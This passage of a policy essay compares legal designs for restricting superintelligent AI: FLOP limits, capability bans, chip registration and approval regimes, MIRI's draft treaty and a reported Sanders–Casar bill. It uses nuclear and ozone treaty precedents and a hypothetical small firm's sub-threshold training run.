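The restrictions would still be useful if they missed some small projects, because even a partial slowdown would keep dangerous capabilities above the FLOP limit for longer. But if they held efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, a single leaked discovery as important as the transformer would bring almost five years of progress at once.

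Governments can also offer researchers other work. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre to employ former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects, to make them less tempted to sell their knowledge. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, but paying a few thousand of them generously would cost little compared with what the industry spends on chips.

### Free inquiry

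The ban on teaching and publishing is the hardest part to reconcile with free speech. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

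A physical barrier also reinforces nuclear secrecy, since someone who knows how a bomb works still has to obtain the plutonium. The need for chips is a weaker barrier to building AI, because each better training method reduces the number of chips needed.

A researcher could also have trouble knowing what is legal. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for up to thirty days without prior approval from the governing council, so an experiment that was lawful when it began might have to stop. A fair system would need advance rulings and no punishment for work done before a change. The draft lets researchers ask where the boundaries lie and provides a channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

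Giving governments the power to question scientists and track their jobs could also help authoritarians. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might give between one and ten people control over the most powerful technology in history. That reply will persuade readers who think superintelligence is coming soon, but those who doubt it would see a guaranteed loss of freedom in exchange for protection against something that may never happen. Independent courts and a narrow legal definition would reduce the loss, but neither would protect a researcher whose government ignores the courts.

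### Adding chokepoints to a universal ban

MIRI's draft is mainly a system of limits and inspections, with a general ban in its first article. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act begins with a ban and adds a pause and a supervising department, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

The pause limits training before anyone has to judge whether a model is dangerous. Once the pause ends, developers must submit plans, which would let officials stop a project early and would make the company, which knows the project best, responsible for explaining it. Prosecutors would need the general ban mainly for people who never applied.

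The ban covers models that a company uses only internally, but the final approval reported by Roll Call comes before public deployment, which leaves a gap. A laboratory could submit an honest plan, train a model far more capable than it expected, and use it internally for months without that approval. To catch this, the department would have to rely on its power to monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle. Sanders and Casar would also have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which could work only if officials found every copy.

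Published accounts of the bill mention export controls but no register of chips inside the United States. The department would have no routine way to discover a developer that rented chips and started training without applying for a charter or attracting attention. The draft treaty has much better sources of evidence, but it leaves each country to write its own penalties, so a member could set weak ones and still comply.

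The Act also cannot bind developers abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The Act would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. In the same week, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

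### Three designs compared

Suppose lawmakers are choosing among these designs:

- The input rule forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP and requires cloud companies to report customers who approach that limit.
- The capability ban forbids anyone to build, own or run a system that can automate AI research, and creates no inspectorate.
- The combined design includes both prohibitions, requires approval for every run above 10^23 FLOP, and registers every large group of chips.

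| | Input rule alone | Capability ban alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons bound | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Persons able to violate | Probably thousands of organisations | Unknown, and growing as training gets cheaper | At least as many in principle, though chip controls stop some of them |
| Persons supervised | Chip suppliers, cloud companies and the largest developers | Almost no one | The same companies, plus thousands of smaller chip users |
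| Cost | Moderate, with much of it falling on lawful users | Low for officials, but high expected harm if many can violate | Highest for officials and lawful users, with the lowest expected harm |
| Visibility | Good for large runs, poor for dangerous small ones | Poor until someone tests or reports a model | Good for registered chips, poor for small hidden groups |
| Durability | A few years unless lawmakers lower the limit | The wording lasts, but enforcement gets harder | Longest if officials can lower the limits and slow research |

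The earlier example used an invented figure of $10 trillion for the damage from an uncaught breach. At that figure, a combined design that costs $3 billion more a year is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an uncaught breach by more than 3 in 10,000. Someone who expects much less damage might reasonably choose one of the cheaper designs.

### A breach below the FLOP limit

A hypothetical firm with 300 employees makes warehouse software. One of its engineers finds a much cheaper way to train models. The firm rents 230 H100s for 100 days, at a cost of $1.1 million to $1.7 million, and trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The model can automate AI research.

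Under the input rule alone, the firm has done nothing wrong. Its run used less than a tenth of the permitted compute, and the cloud company had no reason to report it. Even if the engineer told the government everything, officials would have no legal power to take the model away. They could lower the limit, but the firm would already have its system and could publish the weights.

Under the capability ban alone, the model is illegal, but nobody is looking for it. The firm itself may not understand what it has built until the model starts improving its own training code. If the founders then keep using it, they are probably reckless. The police might find out if an employee called them. They could then seize the computers, and prosecutors would have to convince a jury that the model could do what the law forbids. An expert for the defence would say the prosecution's tests were misleading.

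Under the combined design, the firm has to ask for approval before the training run. An inspector reads the code and refuses permission because the training method isn't on the approved list. This works because the approval requirement applies well below the FLOP limit and inspectors check the method as well as the amount of computing. Without the approval requirement, a combined law would do little better than the capability ban here. The Sanders–Casar bill's reported pause starts at 10^25 FLOP, so it wouldn't cover this run either.

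The firm could also buy 230 second-hand chips and hide them behind its warehouse, where they would draw about 260 kilowatts, too little to make a grid company suspicious. Scher and colleagues think officials could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. This firm's cluster falls between the last two figures, so officials might need sales records or information from an employee to discover it.

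If they did, the case would be much easier to prosecute than under the capability ban alone. An inspector could count the chips in an afternoon and show that the owner had not registered them. The court could order the chips switched off before anyone determined what the model could do.

### Whether early controls buy time or waste it

Supporters of input rules often present them as a first step. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that lawmakers said the data-centre moratorium would allow time to create strong federal guardrails. It would also give companies that want to build a reason to support those guardrails, since construction could not resume without them. Companies that already owned large data centres might prefer the delay, because it would keep new competitors out.

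A partial ban can also reduce the pressure for a full one. In a 1963 treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground, where tests were hard to detect. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had alarmed the public, but governments carried out more tests after it than before. A treaty against all tests followed in 1996 and has not entered into force.

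The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging case. It first required rich countries to halve their production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and within three years its members agreed to end that production. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and members had agreed from the start to review the limits regularly.

Delay would do more harm for AI than it did for nuclear testing, because far more people may become able to violate the prohibition. Negotiators worked intermittently for nine years on START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year for nine years, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10^21. That is below the threshold for monitoring training in MIRI's draft, and a single H100 could perform the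 training in about five months. Efficiency gains that large may never reach such small runs, but relying on that would be risky.

An early input rule is therefore useful mainly if governments use the time it gives them to install better monitoring and agree on the next stage. When they adopt the rule, they could also set dates for tightening it. Scher and colleagues suggest such a schedule for chips. Countries would declare and consolidate data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty days, and then progressively smaller sites as inspectors gained experience.

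There is less reason to delay the universal ban, since it places almost no burden on people as long as few of them are able to break it. A ban on possession is also much easier to introduce before someone publishes a forbidden system and businesses come to depend on it.
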